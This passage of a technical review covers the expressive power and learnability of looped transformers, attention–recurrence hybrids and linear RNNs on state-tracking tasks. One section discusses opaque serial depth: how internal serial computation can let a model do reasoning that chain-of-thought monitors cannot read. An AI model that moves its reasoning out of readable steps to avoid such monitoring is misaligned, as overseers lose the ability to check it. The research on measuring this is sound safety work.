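| About n written tokens | every regular language, including the S5 problem | n |
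| Polynomially many written tokens | exactly P | polynomial |
| About log n loops | every regular language, including the S5 problem | log n |
| About log n loops and polynomially many blank tokens | exactly TC1 | log n |

A loop achieves more than a written token because it passes on the updated vectors at all positions, while a token from a fixed vocabulary carries only a few bits. But even if the number of loops grows as a fixed power of log n, a looped transformer cannot solve P-complete problems unless every problem in P has shallow circuits.

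### What looped models learn

Schöne and colleagues' looped Mamba-2 tracked permutations on sequences four times as long as those it was trained on. Two papers from late 2026 test looped transformers on similar tasks, and both increase the number of loops in proportion to the number of updates. This provides far more depth than the tree needs, so a lack of sequential steps cannot explain a failure on long inputs.

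In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict which of five owners holds each of five colored balls after a list of swaps, given the starting assignment. The models trained on problems with 2 to 10 swaps, with only the final assignment as a label. The looped models ran their block once per swap. All the models below were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths. The table shows the percentage of longer problems on which they got all five balls right, averaged over three runs.

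| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, 1 layer, width 128 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary, 7 layers, width 128 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Looped, 4 layers, width 256 | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary, 12 layers, width 256 | 38.1 | 0.0 |

The first two models use about the same amount of training computation, so the gap between them comes from reusing the layer. At 40 to 80 swaps, every model scored close to zero.

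The looped model's advantage also depended on the input format. In these results, each swap was a single token and the model had no position encodings. Adding standard position encodings cut the small looped model's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. When Jung and colleagues wrote each swap as a short sentence, the model without position encodings failed even at the training lengths. With position encodings, it learned the training lengths but solved only 0.3% of problems with 11 to 19 swaps. Running more loops at test time helped a little. In one run, using a quarter more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but tripling the number of loops raised it to only 24.4%.

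Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, got much further by specifying what each loop should compute. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained transformer with 24 layers, and looped its middle eight. During training, loop k had to predict the state after the first k moves. After every loop, the model also rescaled its internal vectors to their size after the first loop, to stop them gradually growing or shrinking. It was trained on sequences of at most 32 moves, each of which either swapped two of five objects or did nothing. At 512 moves, it gave the complete arrangement correctly 95.5% of the time, averaged over six runs. The best earlier looped model, RLT, had reached 55.7%.

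Both changes were necessary. In a version of the task that trained models on up to 16 moves, models without the rescaling broke down before twice that length, and models that had to predict the final answer at every loop broke down at about twice that length. When Wang and colleagues started with a network that already solved 16 moves in a single pass, it kept that shortcut and never learned to advance one move per loop.

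The method doesn't always need intermediate labels. The first k moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so the model's own answers to shorter problems can serve as targets. Trained this way, the model was 85% accurate at 16 times the training length when asked about one object. It can also learn when to stop, which matters because its answer stays correct for only a few loops after the last move.

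Results were less reliable with larger base models. When trained on up to 16 moves and tested on 256, versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights averaged 72%, 58% and 81%. The best run at each size was perfect, while other runs failed to generalize. The method did not help with finding paths in graphs, where it failed at less than three times the training length. That task has no fixed order of steps, so each loop has no natural intermediate state to predict.

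*PAR* also shows that the theorems on written steps don't guarantee what a model will learn. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model to write out the full arrangement after every move. Its accuracy was perfect at 32 moves, but fell to 35.6% at 64 and 0.8% at 256, which is the chance level for 120 arrangements. A transformer that writes down each state can in principle handle any length, so the failure lies in what this model learned. The looped model generalized better, but at 512 moves it runs its eight layers 512 times, or 4,096 layers in sequence, where a tree would take nine rounds of merging. Neither paper shows a looped transformer learning the tree.

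### Reasoning that stays inside the model

Extra internal steps worry safety researchers, who monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought, because a model that can do more serial work internally needs to write less of it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through a step that people can read, such as a written token. In a transformer, this depth grows with the number of layers but only logarithmically with the length of the text. In an RNN that runs step by step, it can grow in proportion to the length, although a parallel scan keeps it much lower for linear RNNs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) refines the measure and finds that looping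 a block multiplies its depth by the number of loops, and that models with GDN layers, such as Kimi-K3, have more depth per layer than standard transformers. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra makes the model reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and greater depth may be a significant cause, but the public evidence is not enough to tell whether it is.

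## Models that mix attention and recurrence

A transformer that writes down each state can track any number of updates, but it needs a full forward pass for each one. A hybrid model can track the updates in its recurrent layers within a single pass and use attention for recall.

Attention layers and recurrent layers complement each other. Recall needs a large memory but little depth, and attention provides that memory. Tracking five cups through a series of swaps needs little memory but, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a depth that grows with the number of swaps, which a suitable recurrence provides.

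A hybrid can do either task by using one kind of layer and having the other pass its input through unchanged. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill et al.) proves that hybrids can also solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

### State-based recall

The simplest such problem is state-based recall. The input consists of a string of n bits, five pointers to positions in the string, and a list of n swaps that each exchange two pointers. The model must output the bit that the first pointer selects after all the swaps. In a program, the string would be a list called `bits`, the pointers five variables, and each swap a line such as `a, c = c, a`. The last line would output `bits[a]`.

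Suppose the string is 01101001 and the pointers are 2, 6, 5, 1 and 8. At the start, the first pointer selects the second bit, which is 1. Swapping the first and third pointers gives 5, 6, 2, 1, 8. Swapping the third and fourth then gives 5, 6, 1, 2, 8, and swapping the first and second gives 6, 5, 1, 2, 8. The first pointer now selects the sixth bit, so the answer is 0.

In one hybrid solution, GDN layers store the five pointers and apply each swap as a reflection. An attention layer then turns the final value of the first pointer into a query and retrieves the bit at that position.

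The other solution reverses the order. Five attention heads first retrieve the bits that the pointers initially select, which are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1 in the example. GDN layers then apply the swaps to these bits instead of to the pointers. This gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the first bit is the answer. The recurrent layers only have to track five bits, however long the string is.

If the lookup comes first, each pointer must appear in the input as a run of marks, such as six marks for 6, because the attention layer counts the marks to get the number. If the tracking comes first, the pointers can also be ordinary binary numbers. Both solutions switch layer types only once, and it is an open question whether switching more often makes a hybrid more powerful.

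The pure architectures fail at state-based recall for different reasons. For the transformer, suppose the string starts with 1 followed by zeros, and the pointers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The answer is 1 exactly when pointer 1 ends up back in first place. State-based recall therefore includes the problem of tracking one item through a shuffle of five, which is NC1-complete, so a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve state-based recall if TC0 and NC1 differ.

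Any recurrent model fails even without the swaps, because the remaining task is index lookup. This result holds without assuming any conjecture, as long as the string comes before the pointers.

### Blank tokens and Boolean formulas

With polynomially many blank tokens after the input, hybrids can recognize every language in NC1, while padded transformers can recognize only those in TC0. Merrill and colleagues prove the hybrid result for a model that combines averaging hard attention with a GDN that allows negative eigenvalues. Their proof starts from Barrington's theorem, which turns any problem in NC1 into a list of permutations of five objects, where each permutation depends on one input bit. Each permutation can then be written as a few swaps.

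The attention layers write this list onto the blank tokens. At the i-th blank token, they compute which input bit the swap depends on, retrieve that bit, and write either the swap or "do nothing". They can do this because the translation from input to swaps is very regular, and padded attention layers can compute any translation of this kind. The GDN layers then apply the swaps in order, and the final arrangement determines the answer.

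The list can be long. For example, a fixed formula with 1,024 inputs can be a balanced tree of ANDs and ORs ten levels deep. Each level multiplies the number of permutations by four, so the formula becomes about a million permutations and up to four million swaps, each with its own blank token.

Evaluating a Boolean formula given as part of the input is NC1-complete. A padded hybrid can do this, but a padded transformer cannot if TC0 and NC1 differ, and a padded RNN cannot because it has too little memory. Suppose operators come before the values they apply to, so that AND OR 1 0 1 means (1 OR 0) AND 1. This formula is true, but AND AND 1 0 1 is false, so an RNN must be in different states after reading AND OR and after reading AND AND. The same holds for any two different strings of n operators, since some continuation makes one formula true and the other false. The state must therefore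 hold at least n bits, and blank tokens that come later cannot recover information missing from it.

GDN can also solve PNC1-complete problems, so the same method extends to all of PNC1. PNC1 is also an upper bound for these hybrids, and the two bounds match except for a technical condition on how the circuits are generated. Adding attention to a linear RNN therefore makes the model more powerful without moving it into a class that needs deeper circuits. It is not yet known whether a hybrid can evaluate Boolean formulas without blank tokens.

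### Small models trained on the three tasks

Merrill and colleagues trained small models, each with four layers of width 256, on tracking, recall and state-based recall, all written as short programs. The hybrid had three GDN layers followed by one attention layer, so the experiment covered only the solution that tracks first. For tracking and state-based recall, training started with short programs and went up to 64 updates, and the training programs also included some intermediate values. For recall, training used lists of 128 bits from the start.

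The table gives percent accuracy at the hardest setting, which has 128 updates, 128 bits or both. Guessing would score about 20% on tracking and 50% on the other two tasks.

| Model | Tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23 | 96 | 54 |
| GDN, negative eigenvalues | 100 | 68 | 64 |
| GDN, nonnegative eigenvalues | 22 | 67 | 57 |
| Hybrid, negative eigenvalues | 100 | 100 | 100 |
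| Hybrid, nonnegative eigenvalues | 36 | 100 | 57 |

The full hybrid had perfect accuracy at every tested length on all three tasks. Without negative eigenvalues, it still had perfect recall but could not track long lists of updates, and its accuracy on state-based recall fell from 94% at 16 swaps to 57% at 128. To solve all three tasks, a hybrid therefore needs recurrent layers that can carry out the swaps.

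The ranking fits the theory, but the pure models failed much earlier than the theorems require. The transformer was right only 51% of the time after four updates, although a four-layer network could in principle merge that many in two layers. The GDN model lost track of lists of 128 bits even though each layer's state held at least 16,384 numbers. These are failures of learning, so the experiment shows that training can find the hybrid's solution but provides little evidence about what the other two architectures can express.

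The figures also come from the run in the search with the best accuracy at the hardest setting, measured on 256 programs. At the highest learning rate tried, none of the architectures learned state-based recall. A similar division of labour may exist in ordinary text. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, found that Olmo Hybrid's advantage over Olmo 3 nearly vanished on tokens that complete a long repeated phrase.

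### Saving memory with a short attention window

Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, argue for hybrids without relying on circuit complexity. They compare hybrids against recurrent models and against transformers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. One of their tasks is selective copying, in which the most recent number in the text determines how far back the answer lies.

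If the most recent number is 3, the answer is the letter three places back, even when thousands of letters follow the number. A windowed transformer cannot use the number if it lies further back than the sum of the layers' windows, because information can travel no further than that. A recurrent model can easily remember the number, but if the number may be as large as m and may come at the very end, the model also has to store the last m letters. In a hybrid, a recurrent layer carries the number forward, and an attention layer with a window of about m tokens finds the letter.

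Neither lower bound relies on a conjecture. The transformer bound concerns memory rather than expressive power, since it no longer applies when the window covers the whole context. In experiments on selective copying and a recall task with several keys, trained hybrids matched or outperformed pure models with six times as many weights. The hybrids were also about 10% more accurate than transformers on sequences longer than those in training.

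### A chain of lookups

Recurrent layers help much less when a task needs several lookups that depend on one another. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, introduced one such task, sequential function composition. For example, a prompt might list every company's address in every year, then every person's employer, then one person's name and finally a year. To give the address of that person's employer in that year, the model must first find the employer.

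In general, the task has L functions, where L is a number and not the complexity class. Each function z_1 to z_L appears in the prompt as a table. The prompt also contains a starting value z_0 and a query with the numbers w_1 to w_{L−1}. The model must compute

i_1 = z_1(z_0), i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), …, i_L = z_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1})

and output i_L. The tables come in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them, followed by the starting value and then the query.

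A transformer with L + 1 layers can solve this with a width that grows only as a power of log n. At the last token, the first layer retrieves the starting value, and each later layer performs one lookup.

Merging the tables in advance would take fewer layers, but the order of the prompt prevents it. Each entry in the employer table comes after the address table, so it could fetch the company's address early. But the year comes last, and a token in a language model cannot attend to later tokens, so the entry would have to fetch the addresses for all years. The tables are too large for a small model to do this. If tokens could also attend to later ones, about log L layers would be enough.

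Chen and colleagues prove that L layers are too few when

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is their dimension and p is the number of bits per number. Their theorem was the first limit on transformers with several layers that rests on no conjecture. It avoids the difficulty of proving that TC0 and NC1 differ because it fixes the number of layers and uses the fact that earlier tokens cannot see later ones. A one-layer transformer can solve the same task if it writes out L intermediate steps.

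*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* extends the lower bound to hybrids. A model with L − 1 full-attention layers fails at the task even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each of them, provided that Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2)). For L = 2, this means one attention layer and 4,096 linear layers. The proof also allows one more full-attention layer at the start, for a total of L. L + 1 attention layers are enough without any recurrence, so the linear layers do not reduce the number of attention layers the task needs.

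The reason is again the size of the state. Each table comes before the value the model has to look up in it, so a recurrent layer would have to store the whole table.

### The communication proof

The proof treats the model as a conversation between players. Each table has its own player, one more player holds the starting value, and another holds the query. In a full-attention layer, each player tells the players with earlier parts of the prompt what it knows, and they reply. Attention needs only the sum of the weighted values and the sum of the weights from each part of the prompt, so a reply takes at most 2Hdp bits for each of the receiver's tokens. The players with earlier parts then forget what they heard, because their tokens cannot attend to later ones.

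In a linear layer, each player passes the recurrent state to the player with the next part of the prompt. This takes Hd(d + 1)p bits, no matter how many tokens either player holds.

The proof then uses the pigeonhole principle. If a table can take A different forms and its holder sends B bits about it, at least A/2^B of the forms produce the same message. Layer by layer, the proof fixes the messages while keeping a large set of tables that the players with later parts cannot tell apart, and a large number of possible intermediate values.

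After ℓ layers, the players with later parts of the prompt cannot distinguish the remaining versions of table z_ℓ. Their requests in the next layer therefore cannot depend on which version is real, so they cannot single out the entry they need from the next table. After L layers, many versions of the last table z_L still produce the same messages. Some of these versions differ in an entry that the query can reach, so the model must answer incorrectly for at least one of them.

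The linear layers' messages do not grow with the tables, and the tables are so large that even 2^(3L²) such layers barely affect this count. The argument uses only the size of the recurrent state, so it would still hold with a better transition matrix or a nonlinear update.

The size condition means the theorem does not apply at current context lengths. A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16 bits per number has Hdp = 65,536. For L = 2, the bound for hybrids applies only to prompts of at least 65,536^1,024 tokens, or 2^16,384. A sharper proof might lower this threshold, but the present one does not show that any existing hybrid will fail at a chain of lookups. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy* describes the task as theoretical and leaves its practical implications to be tested.

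### Why both results can hold

State-based recall involves any number of swaps among five pointers but needs only one lookup. A GDN layer can apply thousands of swaps because the pointers fit in its state. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of attention layers can track an arbitrary number of swaps. Sequential function composition has a fixed number of steps, each of which needs a lookup in a table. Recurrent layers cannot replace even one attention layer in this task, because the table can be too large to fit in their state.

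The two results also concern different resources. Merrill and colleagues ask whether a transformer of fixed depth can solve a task at every length. For sequential function composition with a given L, a transformer with L + 1 layers can. The lower bound for hybrids is on the number of full-attention layers. A hybrid with L + 1 of these layers can also solve the task if its recurrent layers pass their input through unchanged.

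*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy* concludes that linear layers bring no substantial gain. This holds for the task it studies but is too broad a conclusion about hybrids, because GDN layers help with state-based recall. The theorem is better read as a warning about replacing full-attention layers, since each one removed could shorten the longest chain of lookups a model can perform in a single pass.

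Olmo Hybrid mostly avoids this drawback. Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and Merrill and colleagues replaced these layers with GDN. The new model therefore has the same proportion of full-attention layers as Olmo 3 and loses only the lookups that the replaced layers could make within their windows.

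## What models learn when trained on the separating tasks

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Some diagonal models, for instance, failed to learn groups that they can track in theory. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2022), an early broad test, compared transformers and RNNs on tasks from a classic ranking of languages by the kind of machine needed to recognize them. It found large gaps between architectures on inputs longer than those in training. For example, transformers trained on short parity strings failed on longer ones. More recent experiments also measure how much data a model needs to learn a task at the training lengths, and test which theories predict the failures.

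### How many examples each architecture needs

Failure on longer inputs would matter less if the training data covered every length users need. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models on new sequences of the same lengths as the training data and searched for the smallest training set that was enough.

Their main task is addition modulo m. The model reads up to 30 numbers between 0 and m − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by m. The search for the smallest sufficient training set started with up to 16 million sequences and moved to smaller sets until it had narrowed down the minimum. A set was large enough if at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five random starts each) became almost error-free on new sequences. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

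The experiments used three kinds of labels. With modulus 5 and the input 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0:

- Final answer only: the model reads the input and outputs 0.
- Written-out steps: the model reads the whole input and then writes 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.
- Token-aligned steps: the model outputs each running sum as soon as it reads the corresponding number.

The table shows the fewest training sequences needed to learn parity (addition modulo 2) on a mixture of lengths from 2 to 20.

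| Model | Final answer only | Written-out steps | Token-aligned steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | not learned | 744 | 2,000 |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 64 | 13,400 | 2 |
| Linear RNN with dense transition matrices, 1 layer | 38 | not learned | 2 |

The differences grow with the number of possible states. With modulus 5 and the same lengths, the transformer needed 1,700 examples with written-out steps and 2 million with token-aligned steps. With modulus 100, token-aligned steps and at most five numbers, the transformer needed 8 million examples, while the LSTM needed 13,300. With up to 30 numbers, the LSTM needed 28,500 and the transformer did not learn the task.

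RNNs do worse than transformers when they have to write out the steps after reading the input. With modulus 5, the LSTM needed 68,100 examples in this format, 40 times as many as the transformer. It needed only 80 with token-aligned steps. An RNN that starts writing the running sums after the last number has arrived must hold the entire input in its state, so a tracking task becomes a recall task. The recurrent models also failed in this format on sequences twice as long as those in training, but they were almost perfect at that length when trained with token-aligned steps and mixed lengths. At twice the training length, the transformer scored about chance with all three kinds of labels.

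Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured whether data from one length helps a model learn other lengths. They trained a separate model for each length from 2 to 10 and added up the examples these models needed. They divided this total by the number of examples a single model needed to learn all nine lengths. A result well above 1 suggests that the single model uses the same rule at every length.

For addition modulo 5, both recurrent models scored well above 1, except with written-out steps, where they scored about 1. The transformer scored about 1 or less with all three kinds of labels. With written-out steps it scored 0.28, so the single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the nine separate models combined. The results for the S5 problem followed the same pattern. Mamba shared slightly more across lengths than the transformer with two of the three kinds of labels, but much less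 than the other recurrent models.

The researchers' explanation is that an RNN must work each number into its state immediately, which encourages it to learn one step and repeat it. A transformer can go back to the full input at any time, so nothing encourages it to learn a reusable step. The format probably contributes too. When a model writes its steps after n numbers, the next number it needs is always about n places back. This distance is constant when all sequences have the same length, and 34 examples were enough for sequences of exactly 30 numbers with modulus 5. With mixed lengths, the model has to work out the distance each time.

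A lack of expressive power cannot explain these results, because addition modulo m is in TC0 and transformers can express solutions to it. The figures for written-out steps may overstate performance. The tests supplied the correct earlier sums at each step, so they did not capture the errors that build up when a model continues from its own output.

### Seven theories and one set of tasks

Theorists have proposed several ways to predict which tasks are hard for transformers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compares seven of them on 19 tasks, including parity, majority, bracket matching, lookup, binary addition and finding paths in graphs.

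In one experiment, a four-layer transformer trained on up to 65,536 examples at each input size from 8 to 256. A task counted as easy if at least one run came close to perfect at the largest size. In a second experiment, transformers trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and had to generalize to size 256. The 27 configurations in this experiment combined three model sizes with nine kinds of position encoding. The table gives the number of correct predictions in each experiment.

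| Theory | Tasks it predicts to be easy | Learning | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | star-free regular languages | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC0 | constant-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC0 | constant-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | programs that count tokens and compare the counts | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | a fixed number of message rounds between computers with small memories | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
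| BAPO | only a fixed amount of information has to pass from earlier to later tokens | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | few input bits can change the answer on average | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

No theory was right about every task, and predictions of "hard" were more reliable than predictions of "easy". In the learning experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. This is partly because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard. But an "easy" prediction is also a weaker claim, because it means at most that a solution exists.

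Four of the seven theories correctly predicted that transformers would fail at parity, but three of those four did so for the wrong reason, basing the prediction on what a network can express. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, few enough for a network to memorize all the answers. Yet transformers trained on 65,536 examples of this length got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right, so the failure came from optimization. It also depends on the training setup, since the six-layer transformer of Ebrahimi and colleagues learned parity on strings of up to ten bits from 549 examples.

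Other failures also appear to be failures of learning. The transformers could not learn to determine whether a graph contains a given edge when only the final answer was labeled, but they could when every edge in the list had a label. On binary addition, accuracy varied widely between runs and improved with more data.

Position encodings strongly affected performance on longer inputs, and the best choice differed from task to task. For matching one kind of bracket with unlimited nesting, only one of the 27 configurations generalized to size 256, and it had no position encoding. None of the theories predicts which encoding will work.

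The predictions carry over poorly to large language models. Five pretrained models, tested without intermediate reasoning, failed on long inputs at majority and at looking up an item by its position, although the small transformers learned both tasks. The large models' abilities evidently depend on more than their architecture, as the results on StateBench also suggest.

### Why parity is hard to find

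Six of the seven theories concern what a transformer can express or communicate, while the sensitivity theory, from Hahn and Rofin's *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), concerns learning. The average sensitivity of a true-or-false function is the number of input bits that would change the answer if each were flipped on its own, averaged over all inputs of length n. It is n for parity, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority it grows in proportion to √n, because a single bit matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. For a function that returns the first bit, it is 1.

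High sensitivity is a problem for attention because attention averages. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, flipping one bit moves the average by about a thousandth. To reverse its answer, the network has to magnify this small difference, either with large weights or with layer normalization, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries. If the entries are almost equal, dividing by their tiny spread magnifies the differences between them. But then a small change in the weights can also change the output completely.

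Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable for parity on long inputs. Suppose the correct outputs are 1 and −1, and a wide transformer computes parity perfectly. If its weights change slightly in a random direction, the mean squared change in its outputs is about 1 or more once the inputs are long enough. For comparison, a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of exactly 1. Good solutions are therefore isolated, surrounded by weights that give useless answers. Training has to find one almost exactly, and a solution that is slightly off may work on short strings but fail on long ones.

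The experiments show the same pattern on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the effect of small weight changes grew steadily with length. For three other tasks (computing the majority, the first bit, and the mean of all bits), the effect was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When transformers were trained on 25-bit strings, their error dropped suddenly when they became sensitive to small weight changes.

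Writing out intermediate results removes the difficulty, because each running parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit. Transformers trained this way were not fragile even at lengths of around 300. An RNN that flips the sign of its state whenever it reads a 1 does not need the magnification either.

The theorem covers transformers in which every token can attend to every other, but in language models tokens attend only to earlier ones. It also describes the solutions, not how training moves towards them. The intuition extends to the S5 problem, since replacing any single permutation in the list changes the product. It does not explain why transformers also often fail on long inputs at overwriting, where usually only the last few tokens matter.

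### What counting programs predict about longer inputs

C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs can be turned into transformers. At each position, a program can count how many tokens so far have some property, add and compare counts, and combine the results with AND and NOT. For example, this program checks whether the brackets in a string match:

1. At every position, count the opening brackets so far and the closing brackets so far.
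2. Mark the position if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. Count the marks.
4. Accept the string if there are no marks and the two bracket counts are equal at the end.

The string )( has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but the program marks its first position and rejects it. An attention head can do the counting by giving all tokens so far equal weight. This produces fractions instead of counts, but comparing two fractions with the same denominator gives the same result as comparing the counts. The program is the same for every input length.

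C-RASP cannot express parity, because a program can compare counts but cannot take their remainders. It cannot handle overwriting either, since the number of times each value was written does not show which came last. Extended versions of C-RASP can use some information about position, such as which token came immediately before or whether a position is odd or even, but they still cannot handle parity or overwriting.

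Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that an idealized learner will generalize on every task with a C-RASP program. For each n, this learner chooses one of the simplest transformers that are correct on all inputs up to length n/2. If a program exists, the chosen transformer's complexity stays within a fixed bound, and only finitely many algorithms fit within that bound. Each wrong algorithm among them fails on some input, so once the training data include those inputs, only correct algorithms remain.

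The proof does not establish how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general, and that it can grow exponentially for a restricted version of C-RASP. Real training also differs from the proof's idealized setting, where the learner is trained on every input up to a certain length and fits them all perfectly.

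The predictions have nevertheless held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to strings of up to 150 on the 13 languages and failed on the other four. In earlier work, LSTMs had done well on all 17.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. The regular languages that have one include the whole r-trivial level and part of the aperiodic level. They exclude flip-flops and the word problem of every group with more than one element.

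The researchers tested this on 125 languages, using transformers without position encodings. On languages with a program, models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols stayed almost perfect far beyond that length, in tests of up to 500 symbols. On the others, accuracy fell on strings only slightly longer than those in training. The results include only runs that were perfect at the training lengths, and for some languages the search for such runs could take up to 1,000 random starts. The results therefore show how well a learned solution generalizes, but not how hard it was to find.

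*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* found an exception, a task in which the model has to find the latest earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol that came after it. This task has no C-RASP program, yet transformers in 5 of the 27 configurations generalized to eight times their training length. The paper attributes this to real attention being able to select tokens by their content, while C-RASP can only count. Position encoding probably matters as well. Relative encodings, which depend on the distance between two tokens, worked on this task and may help a model favor recent tokens, while the models of Yang and colleagues had no such help. Transformers with rotary encodings also handled overwriting up to about ten times their training length on StateBench. C-RASP may therefore underestimate how well transformers generalize to moderately longer inputs.

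### Learning to track state from code

Most of these experiments train a model on correct states or answers for a formal task. A language model instead learns by predicting the next token of a text, and the text rarely gives the complete state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation by turning the S5 problem into transcripts of Python sessions. Five variables hold different values, and assignments such as `a, b = b, a` rearrange them. Occasional print commands reveal part of the current state. To predict what they print, the model has to track the earlier assignments.

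The first experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on transcripts of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, the model did well with a print after every command, but its accuracy fell quickly as the gap between prints grew to four commands. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model did not learn the task.

They then trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, with and without negative eigenvalues, from scratch. Each model had about 280 million weights. Training began with 8 commands and a print after each one, and ended with 64 commands and a print after every eight. The test doubled both numbers, to 128 commands with a print after every 16. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues was almost perfect in all five runs, while the transformer and the other DeltaNet failed. The transformer had 18 layers, more than enough in principle to merge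 64 commands in a tree, so its failure during training also suggests that the problem was learning rather than the TC0 bound.

The successful DeltaNet used the mechanism the theory describes. One head in layer 12 consistently set β to about 2, the value that turns an update into a reflection. Restricting this head to nonnegative eigenvalues sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while restricting any other head made no difference.

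### When some updates are hidden

These transcripts show every change to the variables, but in real code a change may depend on a random number, a file missing from the model's input, or the result of an outside service. After a line such as `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, a model can at best assign a probability to each possible arrangement. When a print command rules out some arrangements, the model must set their probabilities to zero and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

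A linear RNN cannot do that division in its state update, because the divisor depends on the old state and the transition matrix does not. It can leave the division to the output stage, because the undivided numbers are still in the right proportions, but they shrink with each step.

Siems and colleagues give an example of a system with three states. A hidden event moves the system from state 2 or 3 into state 1 with probability 1/2. The program then reveals that the system is not in state 1, and the two steps repeat.

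| | Numbers in the linear RNN | Correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| After the hidden event | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| After the information | 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| After a second round | 0, 1/8, 1/8 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

After about 150 rounds, the numbers are too small for the standard 32-bit format and round to zero, which erases all information about the state. A nonlinear RNN can do the division at every step and keep the numbers at a normal size. In this example, a linear RNN could also double its state after each round, because each round halves it exactly. But in general the loss depends on the current probabilities, which can't be determined from the token.

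In many cases, it helps if the RNN stores an n × n table with the probability that each variable holds each value, instead of one number for each arrangement of the n variables. If the program prints that the second variable holds 2, the linear update can set that entry to 1, whatever it was before. This restores some of the table's entries to full size, and the method stays stable if the program regularly prints every variable.

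It fails if the program keeps printing the same variable. Suppose three variables hold 1, 2 and 3, and the program repeatedly swaps the last two with probability 1/2 and then prints that the second variable holds 2. The third variable must then hold 3, but no print shows this directly. The third variable's entry falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and eventually to zero.

These examples show that two natural methods can fail, but they do not rule out every linear RNN. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many tables of probabilities, so a large enough linear RNN could treat each table as a separate state. For ten variables and ten levels of probability, that would take about 10^81 states. The paper reports no experiments with trained nonlinear RNNs, so whether they learn to do the division is still untested. The difficulty disappears if the program prints the complete state often enough,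 because a linear layer can then erase its old state and store the printed one.

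## Whether greater expressive power makes better language models

The DeltaNet that learned to track swaps was trained on Python transcripts that contained little else to learn. Most text does not involve tracking swaps, so an architecture could gain expressive power without getting better at predicting text.

The expressivity thesis predicts that the extra power will help anyway. William Merrill set it out in his 2025 doctoral dissertation, and Merrill and colleagues used it as the guiding principle for Olmo Hybrid. They want an architecture that can represent as many realistic tasks as possible, and they rely on training to pick the right function from the large set it can represent. Older advice in machine learning was to keep that set small, because a very flexible model can fit the noise in its data. Merrill and colleagues reply that deep networks seem to favor simple solutions even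 when complicated ones are available. They would not give up stable training or parallel computation for more power. An architecture that could solve every problem in P in a single pass would be too slow to train on trillions of tokens, unless all of those problems turn out to be efficiently solvable in parallel.

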